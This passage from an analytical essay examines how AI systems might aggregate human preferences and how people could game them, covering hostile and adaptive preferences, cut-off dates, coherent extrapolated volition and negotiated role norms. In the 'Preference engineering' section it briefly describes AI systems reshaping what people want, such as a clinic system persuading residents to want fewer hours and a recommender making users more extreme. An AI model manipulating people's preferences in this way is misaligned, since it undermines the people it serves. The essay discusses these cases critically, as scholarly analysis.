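A designer could instead discount preferences based on their content. According to Cohen, Rawls objected that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others should not count equally with other pleasures, however strong it is. Cohen agreed, and suggested that people who want to equalise welfare could equalise only "inoffensive welfare".

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the weighted sum, also made this exception. In a 1977 essay he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total. He argued that utilitarianism treats everyone as a member of one moral community, but that the hostile part of a person's personality should be excluded from it, while the person's other preferences still count.

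Such an exclusion would matter in bargaining, where Ann got a larger share by coming to enjoy Ben's misery. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from an online reference on AI alignment, gives a more extreme example, which it credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks fail, a randomly chosen person takes control. Assuming that any of the other 99% would create a heaven for all of them, each can expect a utility of

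0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than 0, the value of getting nothing. The 99% would therefore let the hostile 1% use all the world's resources in exchange for not creating hell. If the designer excluded hostile preferences, the 1% would lose this advantage, whether they had always been hostile or had become hostile to gain influence.

Most adopted preferences would pass this test, though, because wanting 12 units of something is not hostile. Someone would also have to decide where hostility begins. A person who wants nobody to eat meat may be protecting animals or interfering with her neighbours, depending on whom we ask. People would have reason to present malice as concern for safety, and to accuse their opponents of malice.

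Other preferences may be too modest. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed these *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was concerned with people who, without noticing, stop wanting what they can't have, and distinguished them from people who deliberately train themselves to want less. In a related point about alignment, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that oppressive social norms can shape people's preferences in ways that seem contrary to their interests.

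People with adaptive preferences, who have learned to want less because they had little, lose influence under many of the rules that reward large demands. Suppose an AI system sets a clinic's weekly opening hours at the average of what ten residents want. Five want 40 hours. The other five want only 10, but would want 40 if they hadn't grown up without a doctor. The clinic opens for 25 hours. Discounting preferences that people acquired for influence would not help the second group, because they didn't learn to want less in order to gain anything.

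To correct the result, the designer would have to estimate what these residents would have wanted in better circumstances. The designer, or the experts who made the estimate, could then overrule what people say about their own lives. Every group would also have a reason to claim that hardship had led its members to want too little.

### Preference engineering

An AI system could produce adaptive preferences on purpose. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. But Cohen notes that you can satisfy more of your preferences by cultivating ones that are easier to satisfy. If the system in charge of the clinic persuaded all ten residents to want 10 hours, it could satisfy them completely while keeping the clinic open for less time.

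Russell's book briefly discusses *preference engineering*, deliberately changing what people want. Baum cites this as a rare exception in a literature that mostly treats society's values as fixed. Russell also warned that a system choosing social-media posts to get more clicks may learn to make its users more predictable, and suggested that people with extreme views may be easier to predict. If so, users could become more extreme without any reason of their own to do so. Russell described how this could happen but not how often it does.

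Since some ways of changing people's values are legitimate, a designer needs to tell them apart. Baum offers three possible grounds for judging a change. We can ask:

- whether a society's existing laws or democratic decisions support it;
- whether it improves or worsens the way a system decides whose values count, measures them or combines them;
- whether it is good or bad according to some independent ethical theory.

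The first ground gives little reason to object when someone adopts a preference to gain influence, since few societies forbid people to change their minds. The second gives little reason either, if an accurate measurement still finds what she really wants. A designer who wanted to discount her preference would probably need an independent ethical theory, such as a view about fair influence. Baum argues that designers can't settle such questions by consulting society's combined values, because the answers determine what those combined values are.

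### Counting only earlier preferences

A simple way to discount adopted preferences is to count only what people wanted on a date before anyone announces the rule. Nobody could gain by changing their preferences afterwards, and an AI system would have no reason to engineer them.

A cut-off date could even remove the motive for killing rivals, one of Baum's forms of manipulation. If the system kept counting the values of everyone alive on that date, the killer would gain nothing from a rival's death.

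The drawback is that honest changes of mind would not count either. In the chatbot example, the five people want settings of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, and the rule takes their average.

| What happens after the date | Average of current preferences | Average with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 4 | 4 |
| The person at 8 adopts 10 to raise the average | 4.4 | 4 |
| The person at 8 learns that the chatbot is safer than he thought, and now wants 3 | 3 | 4 |

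A designer could partly solve this by recording people's aims instead of their favourite settings. If the person at 8 wants as few patients as possible to be harmed, the system could combine that aim with the latest evidence about chatbots. It could then respond to new evidence without rewarding him for talking himself into false beliefs.

But people also have good reasons to change their aims. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks programming an AI with their own values, which would have committed the future to glorious deaths in battle. A permanent cut-off could similarly bind later generations to values they had no say in.

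It would also preserve the results of everything that happened before the date. The residents who had learned to want 10 hours would be stuck with that preference. In Baum's much graver example, Indigenous peoples would make up a larger share of the world's population if not for genocide, and they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. Baum argues that a system that ignores this history effectively accepts that "might makes right".

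Whoever chose the cut-off date would have some control over the result, and insiders who knew it in advance could prepare. If cut-offs became common, organised groups would have a reason to adopt useful preferences before anyone had proposed a particular rule. They could also forge evidence of what their members used to want. People who had published their opinions for years could prove their past values more easily than people who had never written them down.

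A less drastic version would average each person's preferences over the previous ten years. A preference that someone adopted a year ago would have a tenth of its full effect, while an honest change of mind would count fully after ten years. This would discourage short-term tactics, but it would favour people who never change their minds and those willing to adopt a preference useful for gaining influence and keep it for the rest of their lives.

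### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. For instance, the system would prevent an AI from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone might agree that they don't want that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people might not agree on the best one.

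Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would want box B if he knew more. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of what Fred really wants.

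The same method might remove some adopted preferences. If the man came to want 12 units because he had heard only one side of the argument, he might return to 6 once he knew more. He might also return if he learned that his belief had begun as a tactic and felt ashamed of that.

But he might know all this and still want 12. Extrapolation removes Fred's hatred because other parts of Fred reject it, and a Fred who was proud of his hatred might keep it. Yudkowsky's method also takes into account whether people want a particular desire to count, and someone who has built his life around wanting 12 units would presumably want that desire to count. Extrapolation therefore works best against preferences that a person has adopted only shallowly or regrets adopting. If adopting the preference has changed the whole person, extrapolation starts from the changed person.

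This gives people a reason to change their own values thoroughly, though few could do so. They would have to control what they would want after learning everything relevant, and they can't know in advance what that would be. It might be easier to influence how children grow up or which groups have more children. Baum expects that coherent extrapolated volition might avoid attempts to change people's current values but face other kinds of manipulation.

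As Yudkowsky first described it, this method also gave more weight to some of the traits it might be expected to discount. He wrote that agreement would count for more if people supported it with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. People could not make a preference clear just by refusing to think. Yudkowsky would call Fred's wishes muddled if Fred refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B but would be indignant to find box A empty.

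Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demoted these rules to optional additions because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. Arbital keeps part of the idea, suggesting that a small group who strongly opposed cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it if most people cared little either way.

The programmers would decide how the extrapolation starts, and Yudkowsky admits that their choices could have huge effects. He thinks they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. If the judge rejected it, he would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts in total, because trying many versions until they found one they liked would be gerrymandering.

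Arbital adds a check by the people who contributed to the project:

1. The system extrapolates what everyone would want.
2. It extrapolates what the contributors would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and uses this to approve or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the system tries again without the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
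4. If the contributors reject that too, the system shuts down.

The third step excludes preferences based on their content, much as Harsanyi did. The system would also delete any worry the extrapolated people had about passing the check, so they would not adjust their wishes to please the contributors. But real people would have a reason to fund or join the project, because contributors would help decide whether to reject what everyone else wanted.

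A commenter on the Arbital page argues that giving every living person equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who might then refuse to cooperate. The commenter suggests that avoiding conflict might require giving each person enough influence to keep them cooperating. Weighting people this way would reward threats, as bargaining can.

### Negotiating norms for each role

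Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put coherent extrapolated volition into practice. They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A driverless car would follow the rules of the road, for example, while an assistant would help its user without harming others. This wouldn't require putting everyone's preferences on one scale, so there would be no total that a person could raise by wanting something more strongly.

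The more demanding of their two standards for a fair agreement requires that the norms be justified to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this standard, the retired pharmacist who wants the medical chatbot to send every question to a doctor would have to give a reason other than how strongly he has come to want this. If he could show that the chatbot often got doses wrong, the others would have a reason to agree, even if he had looked for that evidence only to win the argument. How he acquired his preference would matter much less than whether his reasons were good.

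Having many systems also reduces the need for influence. If the five people in the chatbot example could each have their own chatbot on their favourite setting, none of them would gain by wanting a 10. This works only when one person's system has little effect on others. For example, two drivers' cars need to follow the same rules about who gives way.

Bargaining returns wherever people must agree. The less demanding standard requires only that everyone be better off than in a fair starting position, so someone has to decide what that position is, and people with little to lose can again hold out for better terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a failure to agree could lead to conflict or exploitation when AI systems harm people other than their users, but they expect people to agree on norms more easily than on how to weigh everyone's preferences.

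They suggest that designers could use the norms people *would* agree on, which would avoid the time and effort that most real negotiations take. This would prevent delays and bluffing, but whoever built the model of the negotiation would decide what counted as agreement. If the model accurately represented the man who never reopens a settled question, his refusals would obstruct agreement as much as they would in a real meeting.

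Some norms would also give particular people special powers. In an example about a model that can produce copyrighted stories, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Holders could not strengthen this veto by caring more, but people would have a reason to seek recognition as copyright holders or as members of any other group with a veto.

Whoever ran the negotiations would have to decide who could take part and which objections were reasonable. Participants would then gain by finding respectable arguments for what they already wanted. The experiments with debaters suggest that some participants would come to believe those arguments.
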